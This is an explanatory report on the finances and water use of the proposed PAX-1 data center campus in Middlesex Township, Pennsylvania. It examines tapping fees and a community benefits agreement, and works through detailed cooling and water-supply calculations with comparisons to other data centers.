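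The deal's long-run effect on existing customers depends on what it costs to replace the capacity. Supplying PAX-1 with 400,000 gpd means the authority will need another source sooner. If new water and sewer capacity then costs $60 per gallon of daily capacity, the $35.25 per gallon collected from PAX-1 will cover 59% of the replacement. Future newcomers could pay some of the difference through their own tapping fees, but existing customers might have to pay some too. Lusardi's claim would be easier to judge if the authority published an estimate of the replacement cost.

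At $5,960 each, the 1,000 homes once approved for the land would have brought the authority about $6 million in tapping fees, less than half of what it expects from PAX-1. But they would have needed only about 169,000 gpd under the 65-gallon rule, so the data center brings in no more in fees per gallon of daily demand than the homes would have. Its advantage is that its developer is ready to build, whereas the housing plan had stalled.

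If PAX-1 needs more capacity than it paid for, the authority can charge additional tapping fees. Another 100,000 gpd would bring in about $3.5 million at the same rate. If the campus uses less than expected, the authority doesn't have to refund anything unless the agreement requires it.

### The other two sums of about $14 million

The two similar sums in the township's agreements from August and September 2026 are separate from the tapping fees:

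| Sum | What it is | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| $14.1 million | Probably tapping fees for water and sewer | The authority |
| $14 million | Community Benefits Agreement | The township |
| $14,153,608.50 | Security for roads, stormwater works and other improvements | The township, only if the developer fails to do the work |

The supervisors approved the Community Benefits Agreement on September 2, WHP 580 reported. The agreement provides the money that can go to projects unrelated to water, such as land preservation or a new police substation, and the township alone decides how to divide it.

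The developer is to pay in six installments of $2,333,334, two for each of the three campuses. The first is due within 30 days after construction starts on a campus, and the second within 30 days after the first building there is occupied. If the developer builds only one campus, the township gets about $4.7 million. The copy that Middlesex Township posted, which has blank signature lines, doesn't define the start of construction. That could matter soon, since Carpenter reported in June that grading had begun for the first campus.

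The township may not receive a payment until some time after it is due. The developer's own lawyers hold the installments in escrow while any legal challenge to PAX-1, current or future, remains unresolved, so residents who appeal an approval also delay the township's money.

If the township uses the money to cut its property tax rate, the developer agrees to pay back what it saves on the land's current assessed value. This adds nothing to the total, because the developer can subtract those payments from the $14 million. For example, if the lower rate saves the developer $20,000, it pays the township $20,000 in place of taxes and $20,000 less in installments, so it keeps the tax savings.

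The developer can post the $14,153,608.50 security as a bond, a bank's letter of credit or cash in escrow, and it is released as the developer completes the work. Middlesex Township's *First Amendment to Developer's Agreement* (2026) adds $21,751,790 of security for Phase 1B, the first data center buildings. These guarantees total about $36 million, none of which is part of the township's gain.

The township gains from some of the work itself. Under the main agreement, the developer must have Country Club Road inspected monthly during construction, repair any part that scores below 50 on a standard pavement index, and rebuild the whole road at the end. It must also build a right-turn lane on Harrisburg Pike. Much of this makes up for wear and traffic that the project will cause, but residents should end up with a new road.

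### The projected taxes and jobs

The largest benefit by far, if it materializes, would be tax revenue. The developers projected $65 million a year in new taxes for the township, the county and the schools, more than four times the value of the Community Benefits Agreement. PennLive reported, in the article GovTech carried, that nobody had independently corroborated the figure. The article also gave no breakdown, so residents can't tell from it how much the township itself would receive. Some of the money would go to the Cumberland Valley School District, which has a budget deficit.

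The developers made the projection when the plans showed 18 buildings. If tax revenue were proportional to the number of buildings, the current 16 would bring in about $58 million. The property's assessed value matters more than the number of buildings. Pennsylvania's local property taxes apply to land and buildings but generally not to movable equipment such as servers, and equipment can be a large part of a data center's cost. The project's $15 billion price is therefore a poor guide to its taxable value. The county's assessment of the first finished building will be the first test of the developers' projection.

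The state gives data centers a sales tax break, which partly offsets the public gain. Young reported in July 2026 that state senator Greg Rothman had voted for a bill to end a major sales tax exemption for data centers. Repeal would raise tenants' cost of equipping the buildings but wouldn't change the local property tax rate.

The job figures come from PowerHouse, one of the two companies behind the developer. It said in September 2025 that each building could employ 25 to 40 people, depending on the tenant and the technology. The widely repeated minimum of 450 jobs was based on 18 buildings. With 16 buildings, the range is 400 to 640. Pay would start at $25 an hour for entry-level work and range from $70,000 to $120,000 a year for salaried engineers and managers. The two companies promoted the project's jobs and tax benefits at a public event in Carlisle that September, according to Pennsylvania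 Data Center Partners' *Middlesex Township Community Event, Carlisle, PA*.

These jobs depend on companies that haven't publicly committed to the site, and the Community Benefits Agreement sets no minimum for jobs or taxes. Construction work is more certain because it has already started. Contractors told Carpenter in June that they expected it to create opportunities for local trades and businesses, but his report to the supervisors didn't include the number of workers.

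## Can so large a data center be cooled with 400,000 gallons a day?

PAX-1 can probably be cooled with 400,000 gpd, but only if it releases nearly all its heat without evaporation and saves its water for hot afternoons. At full power, it would need to evaporate about 12.7 million gpd to remove all its heat, so 400,000 gpd would remove about 3% of it. The developer has described roughly this kind of system but has not given the figures that would show it works.

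At the authority's meeting in October 2025, some residents said they doubted that so little water could cool the campus, according to the PennLive article that GovTech carried. Charles Courtney, the developer's lawyer, declined to discuss the cooling system in detail. When Arlene Darlington, a resident, asked the planning commission in May 2026 about the heat from the buildings, Courtney promised a fuller answer at a later meeting.

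### How much heat the campus gives off

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, because its servers, fans and pumps do no lasting mechanical work and store almost no energy. The cooling system has to remove this heat as fast as the equipment produces it, or the servers overheat and shut down.

The water needed to remove it by evaporation alone is simple to work out:

1. At 1.35 gigawatts, the campus uses 32.4 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 24 hours, and all of it becomes heat.
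2. Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.675 kWh of heat.
3. Dividing 32.4 million by 0.675 gives 48 million liters, or about 12.7 million gallons a day.
4. The allocation of 400,000 gallons is 1.51 million liters. Evaporating all of it would remove 1.02 million kWh a day, equal to a steady 43 megawatts.

This calculation assumes that the campus runs at full power every hour of the day. Data centers usually draw less than their grid connection allows. If PAX-1 averaged 70% of its capacity, it would need 8.9 million gallons a day, and the allocation would be enough to remove 4.5% of the heat.

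The share is also higher in the early years because the power arrives in stages. Pennsylvania Data Center Partners advertises the dates below.

| Power available | Date | Water to remove all the heat by evaporation, gpd | Share that 400,000 gpd could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 MW | Second quarter of 2027 | 4.2 million | 9.5% |
| 900 MW | Second quarter of 2028 | 8.5 million | 4.7% |
| 1,350 MW | Second quarter of 2029 | 12.7 million | 3.2% |
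| 1,800 MW | Possible expansion | 16.9 million | 2.4% |

Even the first campus would be far too large to cool by evaporation alone, and the authority doesn't have enough water to change that. In May, Tracy Gleim, a planning commissioner, said the authority's whole supply was about 2 million gallons a day, with about half already in use. All 2 million gallons would remove only 16% of the heat from the full campus.

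### Evaporative cooling

In a typical cooling tower, pumps send warm water from the building to the top of the tower, and it trickles down through moving air. A small part evaporates and carries heat away. The rest, now cooler, returns to the building to collect more heat. This method uses little electricity, and it can cool water below the temperature of the outdoor air, which makes it especially useful in summer.

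Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the water in the system gets harder with each pass. Operators drain some of this water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. According to the minutes of the Middlesex Township Planning Commission, the developer's team said on March 9, 2026, that the campus would soften the authority's water, recirculate it several times, hold the blowdown in separate tanks and release it gradually to the sewer.

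Water that goes down the sewer removes almost no heat. If Ross's 273,000 gallons of wastewater come from a day's intake of 400,000 gallons, the allocation does much less cooling than the 3% suggests:

| Share of the 400,000 gallons sent to the sewer | Evaporated, gpd | Heat removed | Share of 1.35 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 43 MW | 3.2% |
| One quarter | 300,000 | 32 MW | 2.4% |
| 273,000 gallons, Ross's figure | 127,000 | 14 MW | 1.0% |

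Ross's figure is surprisingly high. It implies that the campus would drain its cooling water once the minerals reached about 1.5 times their original concentration, which is hard to reconcile with recirculating the water several times. Toilets and sinks can't account for the high figure, because the developer estimates 50 employees per building, or 800 for 16 buildings, and at 20 gallons each they would produce only 16,000 gallons a day.

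The 273,000-gallon wastewater figure may be high on purpose, since the developer's team in March described its wastewater projections as conservative estimates for sizing the infrastructure. Or the figure may be for a very hot day, when the campus also draws on stored water. If a quarter of the water went to the sewer, 273,000 gallons of wastewater would mean about 1.09 million gallons of total use. About 820,000 gallons would then evaporate that day, more than six times the 127,000 that Ross's two figures together imply. The developer could settle this by publishing the intake, evaporation and discharge for the same day.

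### What "closed loop" leaves open

Data center companies often describe their cooling as closed-loop. The operator DC BLOX, for example, says in *Water Usage & Our Data Centers* (2026) that it fills and seals its closed-loop systems, and that the fluid then circulates without being continuously consumed or discharged. That can be accurate for the loop that passes the servers. But the fluid has to be cooled again after it absorbs their heat, and the method used to cool it determines how much water the building uses.

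Andy Yencha, a water educator at Penn State Extension, makes this point in *Data Center Water Use in Pennsylvania*, Pennsylvania DEP slides that use the Middlesex campus as an example. A slide on liquid cooling inside the building includes the warning "External cooling loop still required!" If the external loop uses a cooling tower, the data center loses water there, however well the indoor pipes are sealed. If fans blow outdoor air over the pipes instead, it loses almost none.

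The term "closed loop" also covers several designs. In *Appendix J. Draft AUAR Comment Responses* (2026), part of the environmental review of a proposed data center, the City of Hermantown, Minnesota, had to clarify that the dry-cooled and air-cooled options were both closed-loop. So a resident who hears "closed loop" should ask how the system gets rid of its heat on the hottest day of the year.

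Newer ways of cooling the chips can still help. In direct-to-chip cooling, liquid runs through metal plates attached to the processors. In immersion cooling, the servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Yencha lists both among the ways to reduce water demand, along with equipment that tolerates higher temperatures. The liquid can leave a chip quite hot without harming the chip, and the hotter the liquid, the more easily outdoor air can cool it. Air at 90°F can take heat from liquid at 110°F, but it can't by itself keep the liquid at 80°F.

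### Dry cooling and the electricity it takes

Dry cooling transfers heat to outdoor air without evaporating water, as a car radiator does. It can't cool anything below the temperature of that air. When the weather is too warm for the servers, the operator has to run chillers, which use compressors to push heat outside like an air conditioner.

Air cooling needs more electricity than evaporative cooling because it removes heat less efficiently, according to Penn State Extension's *Data Centers and Water Use in Pennsylvania* (2025). The extra demand depends on the design and the weather. Suppose a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity. On an afternoon when chillers had to handle all the computing heat, a 1,350 MW campus would have 1,080 MW for computing and would use the other 270 MW, a fifth of its power, for cooling.

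UC Davis Western Cooling Efficiency Center's *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a liquid loop that needs no external water connection and releases its heat to outdoor air through polymer heat exchangers with very fine channels. The center says cooling uses less than 5% as much energy as computing. At PAX-1's size, 5% would be about 64 MW, leaving nearly 1,290 MW for computing. The 5% figure is for a modular design, and a campus of 16 large buildings might not match it.

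The comparison helps explain why the developer wants the water. Each gallon that evaporates removes about 2.6 kWh of heat, and the chiller in the example would use 0.64 kWh of electricity to remove the same amount. Spread evenly over a day, 400,000 gallons would save about 11 MW, less than 1% of the campus's power. The water is far more useful if the operator keeps it for the few hours when the chillers would otherwise run hardest.

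Dry cooling also makes more noise, since it needs more fans, compressors or both. In the developer's sound model, normal operation produces about 45 to 50 decibels at the property line. According to Middlesex Township's minutes, resident Andrew Dymski asked about future cooling designs at the supervisors' meeting on July 1, 2026. Mike Hess, an engineer who reviews the plans for the township, answered that changes to the heating and cooling equipment would have to be reviewed to make sure they fit the approved noise studies. So if the developer switched to a drier system to save water, neighbors might want to see the sound model again.

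### The system the developer has described

PAX-1 would mostly use a hybrid of dry and evaporative cooling. On July 1, Kelley Brickey of Elizabeth Way asked how many rooftop cooling units the campus would have. Phil Neiderer, the supervisors' vice-chairman, said he expected a "hybrid evaporative cooling system" in most of the buildings and rooftop units only on the first two in Phase 1B, because of equipment availability. Nick Long, who was presenting the plans for the developer, confirmed this but did not yet know the number of units, because the buildings were still in design.

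A hybrid system cools with air alone for most of the year and adds evaporation in hot weather. Long told the Middlesex Township Planning Commission on May 11 that the stored water would be used above roughly 85°F, according to the minutes. This explains why Ross said the campus might take in and discharge almost no water in winter.

Long told the commission that the Phase 2 buildings have their cooling fans indoors and that the generators must be placed where their exhaust won't enter the fresh-air intakes. These details would fit a building that draws in outdoor air, passes it over the servers and blows it out again, wetting the incoming air on hot days. But an office area needs fresh air too, so the details don't prove that outdoor air cools the servers.

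Water use at the first two buildings may be a poor guide to water use at the other 14. Neiderer contrasted the hybrid system with "traditional rooftop air conditioning", which uses electricity and normally evaporates little or no water. If the first two buildings have that kind of equipment, low water use in their first summer would be good news for the authority but weak evidence that the whole campus can stay within its limit.

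The project's environmental report might have answered this question, but the Middlesex Township Planning Commission's minutes from December 2025 record no cooling design from it. Livic Civil, the developer's engineering firm, prepared the report for the entire development, and Hess called it extensive when he discussed his review at that meeting. The design kept changing afterward. In March 2026 Ross was still evaluating filtration technology and waiting for a tenant to choose much of the equipment. At the July meeting, some residents objected that the developer had not prepared a new assessment.

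Neiderer told residents that complete information on cooling would be available when the final plans and building permits were reviewed. The supervisors voted 2–0 for part of the 16-building complex in early September, WHP 580 reported. For any building that already has final approval, the building permit may be the township's last chance to compare the cooling equipment with the water available.

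### What 40 million gallons of storage adds

The campus can use more than 400,000 gallons on a hot day if it has stored water. When John Manta asked about this in May, Gleim answered that the limit applies to what the campus draws from the public system, and that anything more has to come from the tanks.

Each tank would hold 2 million gallons, stand about 51 feet high and measure 80 feet across. The authority's tank beside Interstate 81 holds about 1 million. The developer first planned one central storage site on the land it now calls Phase 1C, then decided to give each campus its own tanks. Doug Graham, a planning commissioner, estimated that the whole site could hold about 40 million gallons, which would take 20 tanks. In the minutes, Long neither corrects nor confirms this estimate.

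Forty million gallons is 100 days of the allocation. Emptying the tanks evenly over 60 hot days would add about 667,000 gpd, for a total of 1.07 million gpd. Evaporating all of that water would remove a steady 114 MW of heat, or about 8% of what the campus produces at full power.

The storage is more useful than it looks when averaged over 24 hours, however, because the campus doesn't need to evaporate much water at three in the morning. If it used the 1.07 million gallons during the five hottest hours of each day, the water would remove about 545 MW then, or 40% of the heat.

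If the campus cooled its servers with outdoor air, it would need to evaporate about 264,000 gallons of water an hour when it is 95°F outside. This assumes that the servers accept air up to 85°F and that the air warms by 20 degrees as it passes them. Evaporation would then have to cool the incoming air by 10 degrees, half of what the servers add, so the water would have to absorb heat equal to half the campus's power, or 675 MW. At 90°F, the incoming air would need only half as much cooling, and the water needed would fall to 132,000 gallons an hour.

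The table shows how many days in a row the campus could run at full power if it started with 40 million gallons and took 400,000 gpd from the authority. Each day has five hours at the temperature shown.

| Share of the water sent to the sewer | Water used per day at 90°F | Days until the tanks are empty | Water used per day at 95°F | Days until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 million gallons | 154 | 1.32 million gallons | 43 |
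| One quarter | 0.88 million gallons | 83 | 1.76 million gallons | 29 |
| 68%, from Ross's figures | 2.08 million gallons | 24 | 4.16 million gallons | 11 |

If a quarter of the water goes to the sewer, the tanks should last the summer. Central Pennsylvania usually gets only a few 95-degree days a year, and the tanks could partly refill on the cooler days between hot spells. But with Ross's ratio, a hot July could empty them. Whether the residents' doubt is justified therefore depends less on the 400,000 gallons than on how much of the water evaporates and how much goes to the sewer.

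The result is also sensitive to the temperature limit. If the servers needed air at 80°F instead of 85°F, a 90-degree afternoon would take twice as much water, and the campus would start using water on many milder days. If they could run on air at 90°F, that afternoon would take none. The choice of tenant therefore affects water use, because the tenant picks the servers.

After a summer that used up 30 million gallons of storage, the campus would need 75 days at its full allocation to replace that water, even if it used no other water. It could therefore draw close to its limit well into the autumn. The first filling would be similar, so the authority should expect heavy use before the campus has any summer cooling to do. Other customers use less water in the cooler months, so that is a better time for the campus to fill its storage.

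Mark Carpenter, the zoning officer, asked in May what would happen if one of the large tanks failed catastrophically, and pointed out that the township typically requires a plan for draining a swimming pool. Long said the tanks are engineered for the site's conditions and include drainage features. When Larry Claycomb, a planning commissioner, asked about algae, Long said the maintenance program would handle it.

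How the campus would treat the stored water is also a little unclear. The March minutes mention balancing the water's acidity and chlorine. In April Ross said the campus would add no more chemicals, according to the minutes of the Middlesex Township Planning Commission. But water that sits in a tank from March to July will probably need some treatment. Anything the campus adds would end up in the blowdown, which the authority plans to sample.

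### How much water in a year?

The minutes of the meetings where cooling came up contain no figure from the developer for annual water use. Josh Asper of Horners Road asked for more refined numbers in March. Ross replied that the calculation depended heavily on temperature and weather data. Graham asked again in May because he thought the public might assume the campus would use 400,000 gallons every day of the year. Long said the engineers had based their estimates on long-term climate modeling and agreed to provide more information on annual consumption.

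The commission discussed the cooling design, the storage and the temperature of the wastewater again on June 22, but Middlesex Township Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026) give no new figures for any of them. This is strange, because even with uncertain weather the figures could be given as a range, such as for a cool year, an average year and the hottest year on record. If the engineers sized the tanks with a climate model, they already have such a range.

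The allocation allows up to 146 million gallons a year. But under the hot-afternoon example, 60 days at 90°F, with a quarter of the water going to the sewer, would take about 53 million gallons a year, or an average of 145,000 gpd. In Delaware, the applicant for another very large campus estimated only 12 to 13 million gallons a year, according to a public comment posted by the state's environmental agency, DNREC (2026). The commenter called that estimate unusually low.

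Engineers compare designs by **water use effectiveness**, the liters of water a data center consumes on site for each kWh its computing equipment uses. Evaporating water to remove all the heat takes about 1.5 liters per kWh. The table applies Penn State Extension's collected rates to PAX-1, assuming that computing equipment uses all 1.35 gigawatts.

| Data centers | Liters per kWh | Average use at PAX-1's size, gpd |
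|---|---|---|
| US average, from an industry website | 1.8 | 15.4 million |
| Equinix, sites with evaporative cooling | 1.63 | 14.0 million |
| Microsoft, Virginia sites, 2024 | 0.18 | 1.5 million |
| PAX-1, if it evaporated 400,000 gallons every day | 0.047 | 400,000 |

Penn State Extension cautions that the research behind the US average is unclear and that Microsoft and Equinix may measure differently. But the gap between the two companies is far too wide for measurement alone to explain. Microsoft's rate shows that a large company can run data centers in a slightly warmer state with about a ninth of the water Equinix uses at its evaporative sites.

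PAX-1 would still have to use little more than a quarter as much water per kWh as Microsoft. At Microsoft's rate, 400,000 gpd would support about 350 MW of computing, less than the first of the three campuses. The hot-afternoon example implies 0.013 liters per kWh, about a fourteenth of Microsoft's rate. That may well be too optimistic, because the example assumes that the campus evaporates nothing below 85°F, and actual systems may start earlier to save electricity or control humidity. The developer's design is physically possible, but it would have to use unusually little water, and the missing annual figure is needed to tell whether it would.

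### If the water runs short

The operator could slow the computing before the shutdown Courtney described became necessary. Ross told Claycomb in April that if the data center needed more than 400,000 gpd, that would be an operational issue, and the data center would have to scale back its processing.

Scaling back would work because less computing produces less heat, but the cuts could be severe once the tanks were empty. In the hot-afternoon example, with a quarter of the water going to the sewer, 400,000 gallons would support only 45% of full power for five hours at 90°F. At 95°F, they would support 23%. The operator could avoid some cuts by running chillers, if the buildings have them, or by letting the servers run hotter. A tenant that had paid for 1.35 gigawatts of computing would have a strong reason to ask for more water first, so the promise to scale back is reliable only if the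 authority can enforce the cap.

The tanks could also protect the other customers. At 0.88 million gallons a day, 40 million gallons would last 45 days without any water from the authority. If a well failed or a drought set in, the authority could ask the campus to use its stored water for several weeks while households kept their normal supply. Carl Ray, who lives in Country Manor, asked in May what would happen if the authority's wells couldn't meet demand. Courtney said that a well failure would affect every user and that the authority would have to find another source. He didn't suggest using the tanks first, though an agreement to do so would cost the developer little in most years.

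Other sources of water look limited. The covenant bars new wells on the site, and when the supervisors gave Phase 2 preliminary approval in July, they required the developer to seal any existing ones. Ross had dismissed treated wastewater in April, but Courtney said at the same meeting that the developer might revisit using sewer effluent if the supply proved insufficient. That would spare the authority's drinking water, but the effluent would still evaporate instead of reaching the creek, so the Carlisle plant's minimum discharge would remain an obstacle.

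Penn State Extension lists captured rainwater as an occasional source for data centers, but nobody raised it at the April or May meetings. An inch of rain on a roof of 153,000 square feet, the size Carpenter confirmed for the Phase 2 buildings, comes to about 95,000 gallons. Sixteen such roofs would collect 1.5 million gallons, nearly four days of the allocation, and the campus will already have tanks to store it. The water would need treatment, and the developer would have to revise the stormwater plans because the rain would no longer flow into the basins. Still, with 40 inches of rain a year, the roofs could in principle supply about 61 million gallons, more than a year's use in the hot-afternoon example.

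## Is 400,000 gallons a day a lot?

400,000 gallons a day is a lot for one customer of a small water utility but very little for a 1.35-gigawatt data center. Some data centers with far less floor space use more. PAX-1's allocation is the most it may use on its busiest day, but many comparisons set it against another user's yearly average, or against only the water that evaporates. This can make the campus look much better or worse than it is.

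### Homes

PennLive's figure of 2,367 dwelling units assumes 169 gpd per home. American Rivers (2026), a conservation group, equates 300,000 gpd with 1,000 households, or 300 gpd each. At that rate, the same PAX-1 allocation would serve only 1,333 homes.

Comparing the campus's water use to that of homes also leaves out how much of the water is returned. Water from sinks, showers, toilets and washing machines goes through the sewer to a treatment plant, which returns it to a stream. Only a little evaporates, mostly from lawns and gardens. An evaporative cooler loses much more because it cools by evaporating water. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of data centers' demands on public water systems, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) put the share of water consumed, rather than returned, at 5–15% for city homes and 70–90% for data centers.

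The table assumes that homes consume 10% of their water.

| User | Water drawn, gpd | Consumptive use, gpd | Homes that would consume as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,367 homes | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,367 |
| PAX-1 at its limit, from Justin Ross's figures | 400,000 | 127,000 | about 7,500 |
| PAX-1 at its limit, if it consumed 75% | 400,000 | 300,000 | about 17,750 |

On a day when the campus reaches its water limit, the comparison with 2,367 homes therefore understates the river basin's loss by a factor of at least three.

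### Other large users in Pennsylvania

A fully irrigated golf course can use up to half a million gpd, according to the Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Water Use by Data Centers in the Susquehanna River Basin*. Spread over 100 acres, that is less than a fifth of an inch of water a day. Like a data center, a golf course needs the most water in hot weather and returns little of it, so the comparison works fairly well. But golf courses often irrigate from ponds or streams, whereas PAX-1 would use treated drinking water. The commission also says most industrial facilities use less than a million gpd, so the allocation is within the normal range for industry.

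Amazon's campus in Salem Township, beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, is a closer match. In March 2026 the SRBC approved consumptive use of up to 129,000 gpd there, less than half of the 277,000 Amazon had requested, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Agency OKs data center water permit*. The limit is for the hottest days and is almost the same as PAX-1's 127,000. Amazon expects to cool with outside air for about 98% of the year and to use roughly four million gallons a year, an average of 11,000 gpd.

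Amazon can also draw up to 1.5 million gpd from the public system in nearby Berwick on days of average demand, but only about 1.0 million on days of peak demand, when other customers need the most water. Middlesex officials have described only a flat cap for PAX-1. Eric Epstein, of the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, objected that nobody outside Amazon knows how much water its finished campus will need, because the company treats that as confidential.

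In Greene County, in southwestern Pennsylvania, the utility company Aqua plans an 18-million-gpd treatment plant for a data center and the gas-fired power plant that would power it, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *Essential Utilities invests in Greene County data center site*. That is 45 times PAX-1's allocation, but it is treatment capacity, not consumptive use, and the power plant may need much of it. At the SRBC's average rate for power plants with evaporative cooling, generating 1,000 megawatts would consume about 5.4 million gpd.

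### Other data centers

A 100-megawatt data center consumes about as much water as 2,600 households, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. PAX-1 would have 13.5 times as much power, but its allocation equals the water use of 2,367 homes.

Four Google sites near Pennsylvania, three in Virginia and one in Ohio, together lose about 1.78 million gpd to evaporation, based on annual figures in a Penn State Extension table. That averages 446,000 gpd per site, which Penn State Extension mistakenly gives as the combined total. The Ohio site, in New Albany, withdrew an average of 1.1 million gpd in 2024, nearly three times PAX-1's daily maximum. It has 275,000 square feet, compared with more than four million planned at PAX-1.

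The New Albany site uses an unusually large amount of water. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a Pacific Institute brief, compiles withdrawals for 65 facilities around the world. The median was 121,000 gpd, and a few very large users raised the mean to 436,000. These are yearly averages, so they aren't directly comparable to PAX-1's cap. In the earlier example of 60 days at 90°F, the campus would average 145,000 gpd over the year, slightly above the median. Few of the 65 are likely to be close to PAX-1 in size, though the companies' reports don't give their sizes.

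Industry representatives often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku put the average for such a building at 18,000 gpd, and for a large hospital at 74,000. PAX-1's cap equals the water use of about 22 large office buildings. Divided among the campus's 16 buildings, it comes to 25,000 gpd each on the busiest day, so the industry's comparison would be roughly right for one building but not for the whole campus.

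Utilities have to build for the busiest day, and PAX-1's daily maximum is comparatively low. Pennsylvania American Water (2025) told state senators that an average-sized data center with water cooling can use 16 million gallons in July, 24,000 in January, and up to three million on a single day. PAX-1 could use 12.4 million gallons in July if it drew its full allocation every day, but never more than 400,000 in one day.

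The peaking factor is the ratio of water use on the busiest day to use on an average day. Han and colleagues estimated it at 3 to 10 for most data centers, and over 30 for one in Wisconsin that needs up to 700,000 gpd but averages about 23,000. PAX-1's would be about 2.8 in the 90-degree example, because the tanks would supply most of the water on hot afternoons. Han and colleagues caution that tanks help less in a heat wave lasting weeks, but PAX-1's storage would be exceptionally large if it holds the estimated 40 million gallons.

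### Gallons per megawatt

Dividing water use by power capacity compares sites of different sizes more fairly. Delaware Currents (2025) reported that Amazon was seeking 480 megawatts for its campus.

| Case | What the water figure measures | Gpd per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| PAX-1, 1,350 MW | Consumptive use at the limit, from Ross's figures | 94 |
| PAX-1, 1,350 MW | Allocation | 296 |
| Amazon, Salem Township, 480 MW | Approved peak consumptive use | 269 |
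| Amazon, Salem Township, 480 MW | Public supply on peak-demand days | about 2,080 |
| Most frugal of 12 large operators, 2024, from Han and colleagues | Average consumptive use | about 370 |
| Five hyperscale operators together, 2024, from Han and colleagues | Average consumptive use | about 3,500 |
| Data center with evaporative cooling, from Han and colleagues | Peak allocation | 5,000–25,000 |

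"Hyperscale" refers to the huge data centers that the biggest technology companies run. Han and colleagues divided water use by the power of the computing equipment alone, not of the whole site. This makes their rates somewhat higher, but the effect is far too small to explain the gaps in the table. Even if PAX-1 evaporated its whole allocation every day, it would use less water per megawatt than the lowest average among the 12 operators.

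Amazon's permit is the best evidence that such a low figure is realistic in Pennsylvania, but the comparison is uncertain because the permit may not cover all 480 megawatts. If the permit and Amazon's estimate of four million gallons a year both cover the full 480 megawatts, PAX-1 would need about 11 million gallons a year at the same rate per megawatt, or about a fifth of the 53 million in the 90-degree example.

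### Where the 5 million gallons come from

News reports and public agencies often say that one large data center uses 5 million gpd, which would be 12.5 times PAX-1's allocation. The figure was circulating by July 2024, when text posted by Three Mile Island Alert (2024) gave one to five million gpd for the "average" data center. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey says "larger" ones use up to 5 million gpd and compares this with the water use of a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. For a town of 10,000, that would be an improbable 500 gallons per person per day.

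In August 2025, WITF (2025), a public broadcaster, reported from a state Senate hearing on Pennsylvania's water supply that a single data center can *evaporate* up to five million gpd. Two months later, Dehoff (2025), the SRBC's executive director, raised the figure to "more than 5 million gallons" in *What About Water?*, a column for township officials. Dehoff attributed it to evidence from other parts of the country and early proposals in Pennsylvania, but named no site. Penn State Extension cites the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington nonprofit. These sources all rely on general statements, and none traces the figure to metered use at a data center.

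Five million gpd is probably too high as a yearly average for almost any existing site, since the highest among Cooley and Shimabuku's 65 facilities was 3.9 million. It is quite possible as a peak. Han and colleagues describe planned data centers in Indiana and Virginia with 8 million gpd reserved or projected, and PAX-1 would need more than that if it relied on evaporation alone. The number is a reasonable warning for a township that hasn't yet seen a developer's cooling plans, but a poor estimate for a campus with a 400,000-gallon cap.

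### Water used to make the electricity

Power plants will also use water to generate PAX-1's electricity. Most coal, gas and nuclear plants make steam and then have to cool it, often by evaporating water. In the Susquehanna basin, plants with evaporative cooling have consumed about 225 gallons per megawatt-hour, and dry-cooled plants about 3, according to the Susquehanna River Basin Commission.

At full power, PAX-1 would use 32,400 megawatt-hours a day. The table multiplies that by the commission's rates.

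| Plants supplying the electricity | PAX-1 at full power, gpd | PAX-1 at 70% of full power, gpd |
|---|---|---|
| All with evaporative cooling | 7.3 million | 5.1 million |
| Half evaporative, half dry | 3.7 million | 2.6 million |
| All dry-cooled | 97,000 | 68,000 |

These estimates leave out power-line losses, which would raise them slightly, and wind and solar power, which use very little water and would lower them. The grid pools power from many plants, so nobody can say exactly which ones would serve PAX-1. But the commission counts only four dry-cooled plants in its basin that have run for several years, so the true figure is probably in the millions.

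The power plants would therefore consume far more water than the campus itself. In studies that Cooley and Shimabuku reviewed, this indirect use was 2.4 to 12 times a data center's direct use. At those ratios, PAX-1's direct use of 127,000 gpd would imply indirect use of 0.3 to 1.5 million gpd. That range is probably too low, because PAX-1 would use unusually little water on site but its servers would need as much electricity as any others.

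This water is very unlikely to come from the authority's wells, because power plants mostly take untreated water from rivers and lakes. The Homer City coal plant in western Pennsylvania withdrew 5.6 million gpd from a creek in 2020, TribLive reported. Power generation consumed 93 million gpd in the Susquehanna basin in 2015. If all of PAX-1's electricity came from evaporative plants in the basin, generating it would add about 8% to that total.

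Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling can use water, but much less than dry cooling saves. In the earlier chiller example, avoiding the evaporation of one gallon took 0.64 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and even an evaporative power plant would consume only about 0.14 gallons to produce that. Andy Yencha's slides for Pennsylvania DEP call this trade "Robbing Peter to Pay Paul", which makes it sound worse than it is. The extra demand on a strained grid is a more serious drawback.

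### The study behind "10 million Americans"

Common Dreams put the Middlesex deal in a national context with a *Nature Sustainability* study by Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*. The researchers modeled AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030, in four main steps:

1. They estimated how many servers manufacturers could build, using the supply of an advanced chip-packaging process as the bottleneck.
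2. They calculated the servers' electricity use from their rated power and how busy they would be.
3. They spread the servers among the states in the same pattern as the big companies' existing and planned data centers.
4. They added the water for cooling in each state's climate to the water for generating each state's electricity.

Water use ranged from 731 to 1,125 million cubic meters a year across the five scenarios. Gizmodo converted this to 193 to 297 billion gallons, the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans. Power generation accounts for 71% of the total and the data centers themselves for 29%. At the top of the range, the water used on site would equal the household use of about three million people.

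Common Dreams reported the headline number correctly but left out most of its qualifications. Ten million is the top of the range, the study covers AI servers rather than all data centers, and most of the water is used at power plants. Readers of an article about a town's water supply could easily assume that all of the water comes from municipal pipes.

The article's comparison with "the entire state of New York" is even weaker. New York has about 20 million people, twice the 10 million in the water comparison, and the paper doesn't make the New York comparison. Common Dreams probably took its summary from Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*, which does, and which has nearly the same wording about 10 million Americans and 10 million cars.

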